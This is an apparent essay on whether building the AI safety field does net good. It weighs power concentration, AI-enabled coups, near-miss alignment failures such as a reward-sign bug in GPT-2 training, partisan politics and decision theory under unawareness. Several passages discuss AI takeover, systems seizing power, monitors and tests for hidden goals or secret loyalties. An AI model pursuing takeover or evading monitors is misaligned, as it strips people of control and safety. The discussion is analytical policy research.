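If an AI model could help someone make a biological weapon, there is a good safety argument for letting only a few licensed companies train such models, keeping their methods secret, and giving the government a way to switch a model off. But these measures also give power to whoever holds the licences, the secrets and the switch. For example, a company that withholds a dangerous model from the public may still let its own executives use it.

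Governments have started to move in this direction. *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that the White House unveiled a Super Intelligence Force led by the Director of National Intelligence in October 2026. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that California unveiled proposals in November that include emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI laboratories. The claim that such measures would concentrate power is only an inference, and these two could have opposite effects. An intelligence chief answers to the president and works largely in secret, whereas independent monitors would let outsiders see what a company's executives are doing with its models.

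Leading the Future, the AI industry's largest campaign network, holds that regulation protects companies that are already dominant. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the groups involved in AI politics, reports that OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and his wife gave the network $25 million. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First, the main pro-safety network. People at two of the dominant companies have therefore funded opposite sides, so their spending doesn't show whether regulation would help such companies. Better evidence would be the number of companies that can still train leading models a few years after a licensing law passes. It would also help to know who can order a shutdown and whether a court can overrule them.

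### Helping one country win

In DiGiovanni's example, a campaign to help the United States win the AI race may make permanent authoritarian rule less likely but an AI takeover more likely.

Suppose that without the campaign there is a 20% chance of a takeover. Suppose also that if humans keep control, there is a 60% chance that liberal democracies shape the future and a 40% chance that authoritarian governments do. The campaign raises the 60% to 70% but also raises the risk of a takeover to 25%. These invented numbers give the following results.

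| Outcome | Without the campaign | With the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Liberal democratic control | 48% | 52.5% |
| Authoritarian control | 32% | 22.5% |
| AI takeover | 20% | 25% |

If liberal democratic control is worth 1 and a takeover 0, the campaign does good as long as authoritarian control is worth less than about 0.47. Someone who thinks a stable authoritarian world would still contain many good lives might give it a higher value and oppose the campaign. The result also depends heavily on how much the risk of a takeover rises. If that risk rose above about 31%, the campaign would make even liberal democratic control less likely, because humans would stay in control in too few worlds.

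More generally, DiGiovanni argues that how much power one's values keep in the long run depends on many things, such as access to advanced AI, influence over governments and armies, and protection from catastrophe. Winning the AI race could give liberal democrats better AI and more military influence while leaving them less protected from catastrophe.

A lead could also make the leader more careful. A country two years ahead can spend a year on safety tests and still be ahead, which a country two months ahead cannot do. This argument fails if the leader doesn't use the time for testing, or if its rival speeds up in response. One could check companies' records to see whether they tested their models for longer when no competitor was close behind.

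The link between field-building and the AI race is partly documented. Concern about AI safety helped bring about export controls meant to slow China down, and the wish to build advanced AI before someone less careful did contributed to the founding of AI companies. But in American politics in 2026, the race is mainly used as an argument against safety measures. When the heads of the leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September, Donald Trump described a "SICK conspiracy" against AI that pleased only China, and added "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *Trump's AI stance is politically toxic*). A larger safety field might therefore weaken the push for an American lead as easily as strengthen it.

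### AI systems that obey their owners

Solving the alignment problem could make permanent rule by a few people easier, because obedient AI systems could replace a ruler's officials and soldiers. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that misaligned AGI poses catastrophic risks, but that aligned AGI would create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse by humans. They think many current alignment techniques, and foreseeable improvements to them, plausibly increase the risk of misuse.

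An AI-enabled coup would work much like an AI takeover, except that the AI systems would seize power for the small group that controls them. Suppose there is a 10% chance that such a group attempts a coup, and that its AI systems would obey in half of those cases. The chance of a successful coup is then 5%. If better alignment raised the obedience rate to 90%, the chance would rise to 9%. It could rise further, because people who would not have risked a coup with unreliable systems might attempt one with reliable systems. But if the disobedient systems would have taken power for themselves, the extra four percentage points of coup risk would replace an equal risk of AI takeover, which would also be terrible.

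It is also unclear how much of this obedience would come from the safety field. Customers pay for AI systems that follow instructions, so companies have a strong reason to develop them anyway. If companies would have done so only a few months later without the field's help, safety programmes add little to the risk of a coup. But by the same reasoning, their work on obedience would do little to prevent an AI takeover, so the argument lowers their estimated benefit as well.

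Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that some approaches to alignment could, in principle, avoid increasing the risk of misuse. They recommend AI control methods, robustness techniques, and above all good governance. For instance, a monitor can stop an AI system from attacking a power grid whether the system is pursuing its own goals or following its owner's orders. This protects the public only if the owner cannot switch the monitor off.

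### Growth of the field as a guard against coups

Some people in AI safety now work on the danger of concentrated power. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks it among the most pressing problems, though the organisation still puts takeover by power-seeking AI first. In a Future of Life Institute podcast, Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought suggests building AI systems that follow the law and their company's rules, and that report suspicious activity to several powerful people. If such systems were in place before AI progress became very fast, they would refuse to help a president or chief executive seize power.

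Preventing people from using AI to seize power would require many of the skills that safety programmes teach. Someone has to train a system to refuse illegal orders from its owner, and someone else has to check that nobody has secretly trained it to be loyal to one executive. Tests for hidden goals could find both misalignment and secret loyalties, so these techniques could reduce the risk of both an AI takeover and a human seizure of power.

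Safety-minded employees can also limit what their own companies do. As a small example, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reports that OpenAI executive Brockman pulled a $25 million donation to the industry's campaign network after a backlash from the company's staff. Employees could lose this influence if AI systems took over their work.

Fear of a coup can also concentrate power. Leaders who think a rival may use AI to seize power have a reason to put their own allies in charge of the AI companies, or to speed up their own AI projects. Giving more people access to powerful AI is another way to avoid concentrated power, but it may spread weapons that nobody can defend against. The best evidence for the optimistic view would be an AI company that let outsiders confirm that its most capable models refuse illegal orders from its own executives.

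### Values that are nearly right

AI systems with nearly the right values could be worse than systems whose values have nothing to do with ours. A system that wants only to make paperclips has no reason to create minds. One that wants as many people as possible to exist, but has not learned that their happiness matters, might fill space with people in misery. Rivals could also extort a system that cares about human welfare by threatening to torture people, which would not work on the paperclip maker.

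A mistake at OpenAI in 2019 is a small example of how this could happen. Researchers were using people's ratings to train GPT-2, an early language model, and had told the raters to give very low scores to sexually explicit text. Then a coding error reversed the sign of the reward. Because the ratings were a good guide to what people least wanted, the model learned to write fluent text of that kind. It could not have done so as reliably if nobody had tried to teach it human preferences.

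If this danger is serious, the benefit of a safety field may not rise steadily as the field grows. The next table gives invented probabilities for three levels of alignment skill.

| Skill at alignment | Complete failure | Near miss | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 80% | 5% | 15% |
| Medium | 50% | 15% | 35% |
| High | 20% | 5% | 75% |

Let success be worth 1 and complete failure 0. If a near miss is worth −5, the expected value is −0.10 at low skill, −0.40 at medium skill and +0.50 at high skill, so a field that grew from low to medium skill and no further would have done harm. If a near miss is worth −1, the values are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.70, and each increase in skill helps. The move from low to medium skill does harm only if a near miss is more than twice as bad as success is good.

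The table is based on the assumption that better alignment has to pass through a stage where near misses are common. Researchers might avoid that stage by building systems for limited tasks, which would never need a complete account of what is good. Some safety work, such as checking for reversed signs and other simple errors before training starts, also reduces near misses directly. The world would probably not be safer if nobody had thought about such errors in advance.

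People who worry about near misses can accept this and still doubt most other alignment research. They think reasonable people could disagree about whether a typical project lowers the risk of a takeover enough to justify a higher risk of something worse. Researchers might learn more by giving many small systems slightly wrong goals and seeing whether the resulting behaviour is mildly or extremely bad, though small systems might be a poor guide to systems powerful enough to settle space.

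### Laws, opposition and parties

A visible movement can win laws that protect people from an AI takeover or a coup, but it can also provoke opponents who block those laws. If safety becomes one party's cause, how strong the protections are when a lock-in event approaches may depend on who won the last election. 80,000 Hours mentions critics who think the field has slowed political coordination by associating AI safety with liberal politics.

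Polls suggest that American voters are not divided by party over AI. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI. ScienceBlog's *Most Americans Think AI Will Make Their Lives Worse* describes a 2026 survey by the Annenberg Public Policy Center in which two-thirds of Americans said the government had done too little to rein in AI, with little difference between the parties. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) also calls partisan differences negligible, though the institute favours regulation.

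Partisan gaps are larger on questions about the speed of AI development, AI companies or the government of the day. In September 2026, 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Republicans care more about competing with China (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). OpenAI's reputation score was one point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024, and is now twelve points higher (Axios, 2026). Democrats have become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI (Pew Research Center, *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP*). That change probably has more to do with Trump's return to office than with anything the safety movement did, and it could reverse under a Democratic president.

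Organised opposition to state AI rules is well documented. The super PAC Leading the Future launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million, after the Senate had voted down a ban on state AI laws by 99 votes (Tech Brew, 2025). According to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026), such groups wanted to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who pushed them. Their main target was Alex Bores, a congressional candidate who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature. The two leading networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries, including $21.3 million for or against Bores (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, cited in Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*).

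Bores lost, although most of the $21.3 million probably came from the pro-safety side, since Hashim and Irwin put the industry network's spending against him at $8.2 million. They also note that Micah Lasher, who won the primary, has since endorsed "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. So even if the industry's money helped defeat Bores, it did not secure a nominee who opposes regulation.

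By the November midterms, pro-safety and populist groups had outspent the industry side by $44.4 million to $27.9 million, according to Gage. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that the industry network lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, and that Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". Public First had deliberately backed candidates from both parties, but most of its Republicans lost while its Democrats won.

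Gage warns that the effect of the campaign money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave, in which the party gained more than 40 House seats. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) cites a poll in which fewer than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as their most important issue. In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% called them a crucial or major factor in their vote. The two results are compatible, because an issue can matter to many voters even if almost none of them rank it first.

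Most of the movement's newly elected allies are now in one party, although its largest network tried to avoid that. The bills are less partisan. Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan wrote the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal rules for the most advanced AI. The Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee supports a "kill switch" for models that go rogue. Leading the Future even spent $200,000 supporting a Republican who co-sponsors the AI Kill Switch Act.

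Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects a stronger law than the FRONTIER Act early in 2027, with mandatory testing and approval of the most powerful models. One reason is that large majorities leave Democrats with less need to compromise, though Trump would still have to sign the law. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, also expect the Democrats to divide over the details. If a law does pass mainly with Democratic votes, a later Republican majority would have less reason to keep it. Hashim and Irwin suspect that the industry's donors will return in 2028 with a much more partisan plan. Votes in the new Congress will be better evidence than polls, especially if Republicans who supported AI bills before the election stop doing so.

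Some people in the field think its habits invite opposition. They describe a community that feels unusually responsible for preventing disaster, expects the rest of the world to act too late, and concentrates on winning over elites. In their view, this community seeks influence more than most movements do, and other people notice and resist. Others reply that this describes one network in the San Francisco Bay Area better than it describes the whole field, which includes many academics with no connection to that network. The criticism applies more strongly to training programmes that place more of their graduates in senior jobs without explaining their work to the public.

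### Shared errors and shared values

The field's growth has depended heavily on a few programmes and one large funder, Coefficient Giving. If people learn about AI risk from the same courses and get grants from the same organisation, they may make the same mistakes and come to share values that most of the world does not hold.

Shared mistakes matter because safety work relies on people checking each other. Suppose three reviewers examine the case for releasing a model, and each has a 30% chance of missing a fatal flaw. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is 0.3³, or 2.7%. Now suppose there is a 20% chance that the flaw lies in a blind spot they share from their training. In that case all three miss it; otherwise each has an independent 12.5% chance of missing it. Each reviewer's overall chance of missing the flaw is still 30%, but the chance that all three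 miss it is now about 20%. Adding ten more reviewers from the same programmes would hardly lower that chance, but adding one with a different background might.

These shared errors could contribute to a loss of control to AI, while shared values bear more on whose ideals become permanent. Joe Carlsmith, for example, moved from the field's largest funder to Anthropic to help design Claude's character, which is one way a small community's views could reach a system that huge numbers of people use. If later systems keep that character and become very powerful, the community's views might last much longer than the community. This could be good if its members mainly want to leave big moral questions open, and bad if they build in confident answers that turn out to be wrong.

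The recruitment data do not show how much people in the field agree. Its members argue publicly about whether to work for AI companies, whether techniques like RLHF were a mistake and whether to slow AI down. But people who disagree about strategy can still share assumptions that none of them thinks to question, such as an impartial view of ethics or a belief that a few technical experts will decide the outcome.

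Growth may already be making the movement more varied. Gage reports that Guardrails Alliance, one of the new political groups, draws on teachers' unions as well as employees of AI companies. Its supporters worry mainly about who controls AI, whereas many researchers joined the field because they feared humans would lose control of AI. These newcomers may have little influence on technical decisions inside AI companies, where shared blind spots could do the most damage. Funders could test for such blind spots by giving the same flawed safety case to graduates of several programmes and to engineers from outside the field, then comparing which flaws each group misses.

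## Whether side effects make capacity-building as uncertain as direct work

Field-building can change how fast AI develops and who controls it, and most people would simply weigh these side effects against its benefits. DiGiovanni thinks they do more damage than that, because they leave nobody able to say whether capacity-building is better than the alternatives. Beneath Vinding's essay in August 2026, DiGiovanni called this "my core objection to capacity-building". Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

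1. We understand the full consequences of any concrete capacity-building strategy only coarsely.
2. Those consequences plausibly include large off-target effects on lock-in events.
3. We cannot robustly evaluate our effects on lock-in events.
4. If such effects dominate a strategy's impact, we cannot rank it against the alternatives.

If all four are true, capacity-building is no more robust than direct work. A funder who had given up on direct work because nobody could tell whether it did more good than harm would gain nothing by funding training instead. The argument requires only that nobody can tell whether the good side effects outweigh the bad, not that they are mostly bad.

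### Discoveries that reversed a verdict

The evidence for the first premise is partly historical. People who try to do good on a very large scale have often learned something that made a promising plan look harmful. DiGiovanni infers that they will probably make similar discoveries about their current plans, and calls this inference a pessimistic induction.

In Toby Tremlett and DiGiovanni's *AMA* (2026), an online question-and-answer session that July, DiGiovanni suggested that campaigns against eating beef may be the clearest case. These campaigns may have put more animals into factory farms, because some people who give up beef eat chicken instead, and it takes many chickens to supply as much meat as one cow. Many people who cared about farmed animals had thought the campaigns were obviously good.

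Other cases are closer to AI safety. Early warnings about AI helped inspire the companies that now build it. Building the effective altruism movement seemed clearly worthwhile until FTX, Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, collapsed and many people turned against the movement. In 2024, many people who worried about AI became more open to the US government taking over the leading AI projects to beat China. If China is unlikely to have enough computing power to win, a takeover might mainly make an AI-enabled coup easier. DiGiovanni also mentions the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel's argument that preventing an early nuclear war could be bad in the long run, if that war would have involved weaker weapons and frightened people into preventing a worse one.

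A choice that looked good can also prove bad without anyone discovering a new harm. Suppose a researcher gives up work worth 10 units to run a training programme that seems to be worth 12. If the programme turns out to be worth only 8, the move has done harm, even though the programme itself does good.

These cases show that reversals happen, but not how often, because nobody has kept a matching list of plans that still look good. Spaceguard's search for asteroids would be on that list, at least for people who think human survival is good. Vinding also observes that reversals seem to have affected specific large-scale plans more often than efforts to learn more and save resources. This is somewhat reassuring about saving money and doing private research, but less so about field-building, because warning people about AI and building a movement are both high-footprint capacity-building.

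### Unknown risks or misjudged ones

One questioner in the *AMA* doubted that these cases involve unawareness at all. Bostrom named the attention hazard in 2011. The questioner remembered someone arguing at a 2015 conference that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Yudkowsky's organisation, did more harm than good for this reason. The questioner also thought Tomasik had written about the problem with beef and chickens in 2007. On this view, people knew about the risks and "mis-estimated" them. The questioner added that effective altruists once expected to keep discovering considerations that would overturn their priorities, but now mostly discuss a more precise version of what they discussed in 2016.

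Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* is further evidence that people knew about the attention hazard early on. It describes an early field that tried to work as quietly as possible for fear of setting off a race to superintelligence.

DiGiovanni replied that people often knew only in general terms that publicity could backfire, and arguably gave this risk too little weight because they had no detailed picture of how it would happen. In 2011, for example, someone could worry about attention in general without imagining that a book about the dangers of AI would help inspire OpenAI.

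This explains some cases reasonably well, but almost any wrong estimate could be blamed on a lack of detail. A fairer test is whether people change their minds when someone fills in the detail, before any new evidence arrives. The beef campaigns pass this test, because anyone could have known that people replace beef with chicken and that chickens are small, and people changed their verdict when someone put the two facts together. The AI companies fit less well, since people revised their view of early AI safety work mainly after seeing what the companies did.

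Which description is right may not matter much for the first premise, because people who misjudge known risks also have a poor grasp of what their plans will do, but it does matter for what to do next. Funders can reduce their uncertainty by measuring the main risks of field-building, as MATS did when it looked up where its alumni worked, but only if those risks are already on the list.

Another participant in the *AMA* thought the history of effective altruism was too short to settle the question, and suggested looking back a thousand years, when alchemists seeking an elixir of eternal life developed gunpowder and could hardly have imagined modern war. The first questioner answered that research on how long the effects of historical events persist generally finds weaker effects than one might expect, but agreed that a lack of recent reversals doesn't rule out future ones.

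### Estimating how many surprises remain

The pessimistic induction can also be turned into a calculation. Ben West (2026), in *Unawareness as a computational constraint*, argues that people are often unaware of a consideration only because they have not had time to work out what follows from facts they already know. West then asks how likely further thought is to reverse a verdict.

Let *v* be someone's current estimate of how much better one option is than another, and let *R* be the total squared change they expect in that estimate if they keep thinking. West assumes that a reasonable person cannot predict the direction of their own future changes of mind, since otherwise they should change it now. A standard result in probability theory, Cantelli's inequality, then gives:

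P(flip) ≤ 1 / (1 + *v*² / *R*)

As an invented example, suppose *v* is 10 and the three most recent considerations moved the estimate by 16, 8 and 4. If each later one moves it half as far as the one before, the remaining movements are 2, 1, 0.5 and so on, and *R*, the sum of their squares, is about 5.3. The chance of a reversal is then at most 1 / (1 + 100/5.3), or about 5%. If *R* were 900, the limit would be 90%, which offers little reassurance.

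So West's answer depends on whether people tend to think of the most important considerations first. West thinks they do, at least by their own judgment, and compares them to the chess program Stockfish, which searches for longer when its preferred move keeps changing and plays the move once it has stayed the same for several rounds. A commenter objected that chess programs judge positions well because they have learned from a huge number of games, and nobody has comparable experience of the long-run future. West accepted that this makes *R* harder to estimate, but thought that arguing about the size of *R* was progress. West also concedes that there would be no useful limit if a wild new consideration turned up every day.

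This is a good reason not to treat every past reversal as a sign of endless reversals to come, but it answers only part of the worry about capacity-building. The calculation covers surprises that come from thinking harder about known facts, whereas much of our uncertainty about a training programme comes from missing information, such as what its graduates will be doing in ten years. The calculation also starts from a single estimate *v*. DiGiovanni thinks the evidence supports many estimates, some positive and some negative, and West's method would give a separate limit for each but no way to choose among them.

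### Whether a better theory of movements would help

Ngo is more hopeful, arguing that past mistakes have taught us lessons that apply to new cases. One lesson is that people could have prevented many of these mistakes by relying less on explicit models. Ngo asked DiGiovanni whether we would still be clueless about founding AI safety movements if we had a theory of society and politics about as good as twentieth-century economics.

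In the *AMA*, someone asked DiGiovanni about a theory of movements that try to shape a transformative technology. Was the main worry that no such theory exists yet, that nobody could test it because nobody can observe the value of the far future, or that it would leave out whatever matters most? DiGiovanni said it was mostly that the theory doesn't exist, but didn't rule out the other two.

DiGiovanni sets a very high standard for trusting such a theory, though it doesn't require observing the far future. Good predictions over a few years would not show that the theory was precise enough about the long-run future. The important factors also seem far too many and too tangled for any usable theory to capture in enough detail. DiGiovanni therefore suspects that we would remain clueless, but admits that this is hard to judge without knowing what the theory would look like. Sufficiently advanced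 AI might solve the problem, unless some of the relevant facts can never be known, such as what happens in worlds that have no causal connection with ours.

A theory of movements could still be very useful to people who are less uncertain than DiGiovanni about which future would be better. They might learn from it how often movements that warn about a technology end up speeding it up, and what the movements that avoided this did differently.

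### Possible effects and dominant effects

Vinding accepts the second premise, that large off-target effects are plausible. That isn't enough to support the argument, because the last premise applies only if those effects dominate the strategy's impact, and a large effect can be possible but matter little.

For example, a graduate of a training programme might found a leading AI company. Suppose this would do a thousand times as much harm as the programme is expected to do good. If the chance of it is one in 10,000, the expected harm is a tenth of the expected benefit, and the programme is still clearly worthwhile. If the chance is one in 100, the expected harm is ten times the benefit. Funders could narrow the range of plausible chances by checking how many of the thousands of graduates of such programmes have founded a leading AI company, although a future company might not resemble the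 ones they know about.

DiGiovanni expects off-target effects to dominate for much the same reason as with bed nets. But bed nets are meant to save lives now, so the enormous size of the future multiplies only their side effects. An AI safety programme is meant to affect lock-in events, so the size of the future multiplies its intended benefit as well.

Suppose the programme's intended effect is to lower the probability of a permanent catastrophe by five in a billion, and its side effects could raise or lower that probability by up to two in a billion. Overall, the programme then lowers the probability by three to seven in a billion. It is good on balance whether the future holds 10¹⁴ people or 10²⁴, provided the catastrophes are all about equally bad. If the side effects could be as large as twenty in a billion in either direction, the programme might raise the probability by as much as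 fifteen in a billion or lower it by as much as twenty-five.

Whether side effects dominate in AI safety depends on how large they are relative to the intended effect, so the comparison with bed nets doesn't establish that they do. The evidence on their relative size is mixed. A programme that adds ten ordinary researchers to the AI industry probably brings powerful AI forward by only a couple of days. But helping to start OpenAI or Anthropic could easily have had a larger effect than everything early field-building was meant to achieve.

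### Whether the unknown effects cancel out

DiGiovanni's case for the third premise rests on how vaguely we conceive of the possible end states and how unpredictably interventions affect them. The most common reply is MacAskill's, that unknown effects cancel out. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher whom DiGiovanni quotes, gives another version. If he has no idea what unforeseen events will look like, and no reason to think they will make some outcome more or less likely, he leaves his probability unchanged but becomes less sure that it will stay there.

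DiGiovanni answers that new discoveries break the symmetry. Suppose a funder starts by assuming that the unknown effects of a training programme are worth zero on balance. The funder then learns of one possible backfire on DiGiovanni's list, which is that the field's writing about misaligned AI ends up in companies' training data and may teach models to be misaligned. This could suggest that there are more undiscovered harms, or it could make the funder more optimistic about the remaining unknown effects, since one harm is no longer among them. It would be a remarkable coincidence if these reasons for pessimism and optimism were equally strong, so the funder can't simply go back to assuming that the unknown effects are worth zero.

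When DiGiovanni published a summary of the argument in June 2026, Robi Rahman commented that this was "great news", because if a discovery shows which way our estimates are biased, we should correct them and act on the result. DiGiovanni replied that the discovery gives us reasons to correct them in several directions, and that the overall correction is ambiguous. This is different from having no reason to correct them. For instance, the funder might have begun with two admissible distributions, with the unknown effects worth −10 under one and +10 under the other. After the discovery, the first value might fall to −14 and the second rise to +12.

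A questioner in the *AMA*, posting on behalf of Anthropic's AI model Claude, pressed the point with an example from the philosopher James Joyce. An urn contains coins that are black on one side and grey on the other. Some are biased, but for every coin that favours grey there is another that favours black by the same amount. If someone draws a coin and tosses it, the probability of grey is exactly one half, even though the coin could have any bias. The questioner asked why we shouldn't treat undiscovered effects the same way.

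DiGiovanni agrees about the coin but thinks undiscovered effects are different. We know that the coins in the urn balance, whereas we don't know that the undiscovered effects of a training programme do. We can also have reason to think a set is lopsided without being able to name anything in it. For example, a shopkeeper who knows that unhappy customers write in more often than happy ones has reason to think the silent customers are happier on the whole than those who wrote, even without knowing what any silent customer thought.

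I find that DiGiovanni's answer succeeds against exact cancellation.

It does not show how far from zero the unknown effects could be, which the questioner asked next. The unknown effects defeat the comparison only if they could be large enough to outweigh what we do know. If their imbalance could be worth at most 3 units either way, for example, a programme with a known advantage of 5 would still come out ahead.

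### The step from large unknown effects to no ranking

Vinding agrees that any capacity-building strategy is in a sense highly non-robust, but denies that this prevents us from comparing it with anything else. Vinding calls it "a big leap" to go from the claim that coarsely understood side effects probably dominate a strategy's impact to the claim that no comparison involving that strategy is justified. Even under maximality, a strategy with huge and uncertain side effects could have a higher expected value than its alternative under every admissible distribution. And under a rule that allows one option to be better to some degree, Vinding sees no reason why such effects should do more than weaken the comparison.

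DiGiovanni replied that the 2025 series gives general arguments for the step. The worry is that our understanding is so coarse that even how much better one option is becomes hopelessly vague, which would bring back all the same problems. DiGiovanni accepts that a good argument about two specific options could overcome this, but thinks "the burden of proof seems quite high".

Vinding also argued that unawareness counts in favour of capacity-building, because much of the point of capacity is to act on considerations nobody has thought of yet. DiGiovanni asked for a fuller version of this argument and replied that the ability to respond to new considerations doesn't help if off-target effects still dominate the strategy's impact.

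Both sides accept that imprecise quantities can sometimes be compared, even when the uncertainty is large. In reply to a competition entry, DiGiovanni agreed that someone can be sure of lifting less than a very muscular person while being unsure how much either of them can lift.

### Unknown effects that both options share

Suppose option A is worth 5 + *X* and option B is worth *X*, where *X* is the value of unknown effects on lock-in events. Under the admissible distributions, *X* could be anywhere from −100 to 100.

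| Value of *X* | A | B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100 | −95 | −100 | 5 |
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| 100 | 105 | 100 | 5 |

Unknown effects dominate both options, since *X* can be twenty times as large as the known difference between them. We cannot say whether either option is better than doing nothing. Yet A is better than B under every distribution, so it is better even by the demanding standard of maximality. The fourth premise is therefore false as a general claim. We may still be able to rank a strategy against some alternatives even if its impact consists almost entirely of effects we cannot evaluate.

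Now suppose B is worth *Y*, which also lies anywhere from −100 to 100 but is unrelated to *X*. Each option has the same range as before, but A's lead is now 5 + *X* − *Y*. That could be anywhere from −195 to 205, so we can't tell which option is worth more.

Between these extremes, the result depends on how closely the unknown effects match. A's known lead is 5 units. If *Y* is always 97% of *X*, the unknown effects differ by at most 3, so A is better by between 2 and 8. If *Y* is 90% of *X*, they can differ by 10, so A could be anywhere from 5 units worse to 15 units better.

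A real example might be two versions of the same training course. Both recruit thirty people from the same universities and send them to the same kinds of jobs, but one has a better reading list at no extra cost. Adding thirty people to AI safety will have roughly the same effect on the long-run future with either course, so it seems reasonable to prefer the better reading list without first working out whether the field as a whole does good.

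DiGiovanni would probably doubt that any two real options match so closely. A different reading list changes what some graduates think and perhaps where they work, and a single graduate could matter enormously. When asked about this kind of case, DiGiovanni accepted that a comparison might be possible in one thought experiment, "trapped in a box", but could not think of a real-world equivalent. The objection is strongest when there is some reason to expect the difference to matter, for instance if the new reading list makes working for AI companies sound more attractive. If the options differ only by accidents, such as who sits next to whom, there is little reason to expect those accidents to favour either option, although DiGiovanni doubts even this.

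### Unknown effects that differ

A successful training programme produces more research than its organisers could have done themselves, so its unknown effects can differ from those of direct work even though many trainees go on to do the same research. In the earlier example, the programme led to 7.5 times as much work. Suppose that the amount of AI control research the organisers could have done is worth 2 if such research helps and −1 if it backfires.

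| Option | If the research helps | If it backfires |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Organisers do the research | 2 | −1 |
| Programme whose recruits do the same research regardless | 15 | −7.5 |
| Programme whose recruits first find out whether it helps | 15 | 0 |
| The same, if recruiting itself has side effects of −10 to 10 | 5 to 25 | −10 to 10 |

If the recruits do the same research, the programme is much better than direct work in one column and much worse in the other. The programme multiplies the unknown effect, so the effect doesn't cancel out of the comparison even though it comes from the same source in both options. This is the clearest way capacity-building could have the same uncertainty as direct work, and it requires no side effects.

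Vinding's point about acting on new considerations applies to the fourth row. If the recruits can find out whether the research helps before they do it, the programme is better than direct work in both columns and never worse than doing nothing. They could realistically find out, for example, whether a monitoring technique makes companies complacent, but finding out the value of the long-run future is much less realistic.

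DiGiovanni is not satisfied because, as the last row shows, recruiting people has effects that occur whatever the recruits later learn. A book or a course may inspire someone to found an AI company before anyone discovers that this was a mistake. The recruits could repair some of this damage, a hedge DiGiovanni considers, but this fails if the harm is irreversible by the time they know how to fix it, or if the programme didn't empower people who share our values. Once a lock-in event has happened, any effect on it is irreversible almost by definition.

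Capacity-building is therefore as hard to rank as direct work only when its unknown effects differ from those of the alternative by enough to outweigh the known advantage. When the alternative is doing nothing, all of capacity-building's unknown effects count. When the alternative is a team of researchers, the effects that count come from publicity, from graduates who start companies or gain political power, and from the amount of extra work. The team may also have unknown effects of its own if its techniques make AI systems easier to sell. A donor choosing between two similar courses can ignore most of these effects and consider only those that differ between the two.

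## Capacity-building that tries to change little: saving, private research and selective networks

Much of the uncertainty about field-building comes from what it does before anyone uses the capacity it creates. For example, a book might inspire a rival AI company, or a graduate might take a job in pretraining. Someone who fears such effects could try to build capacity while changing as little as possible for now. They could save money, do research and show it to only a few people, or get to know a few influential people who share their priorities. DiGiovanni calls this low-footprint capacity-building, and it is the kind Vinding mainly defends.

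### What leaves a small footprint

The argument for this kind of capacity-building is that a future self with more money or information will presumably make better choices than we can now, so gaining either is an improvement, provided that we change little else along the way. That condition is hard to meet. A rough test is to imagine that nobody ever uses the capacity, and ask how much building it would still have changed the world.

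| Example | What changes even if nobody uses it | What the organiser can undo |
|---|---|---|
| Private savings fund | Whatever the money would have bought does not happen | Most of it, by spending the money |
| Unpublished research | The plans of the author and a few readers | Little, but few people are affected |
| Fellowship for eight people | Eight careers, the jobs they left, the friends they made | Very little |
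| Free public course | What thousands of people believe, and where some of them work | Almost nothing |

The savings fund passes the test best, and the public course clearly fails it. The fellowship may not pass even though it has only eight people, because small events can have long consequences. *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* includes testimonials from two people who attended Impact Generator, a small series of workshops in the San Francisco Bay Area in 2022. Max Nadeau met someone there who offered him a teaching job at Redwood Research, which led to an internship and then a job making grants for technical AI safety. Rachel Weinberg met someone who was about to rescue a conference at short notice. Helping with that conference inspired her to found another, The Curve.

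Even a grant to one person, which wouldn't look like movement-building at the time, can have large effects. Marius Hobbhahn began doing safety research on the side with a personal grant, then paused his doctorate, joined MATS and founded Apollo.

Selective networks raise a different problem, because a private network can still have large effects. If a researcher introduces a senior official to an AI company's head of safety, no newspaper will report it, but the introduction could affect a law or a release decision. A network's effects depend on how much power each member has, as well as on the number of members.

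Most AI safety programmes therefore have a large footprint. The field now has more than twenty research fellowships, as well as student groups, conferences, online courses and videos. Bergal's main argument for such programmes is that they reliably change people's careers. To the extent that she is right, their footprint is large, because those changes occur whether or not anyone later finds a better use for the people. A programme could have a small footprint only if it mostly helped people already in the field, for example by giving researchers at safety organisations three months to study a question they otherwise had no time for.

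This matters for Vinding's defence of building flexible resources, which include money, people and whatever helps to attract and train more people. Vinding describes building these resources as relatively low-footprint and is more tentative about high-footprint capacity-building. But DiGiovanni classes community-building as high-footprint, and the examples above suggest that attracting people belongs there too. Vinding's case for saving and research therefore gives less support to a programme like MATS than one might expect from calling them all capacity-building.

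### The value of keeping options open

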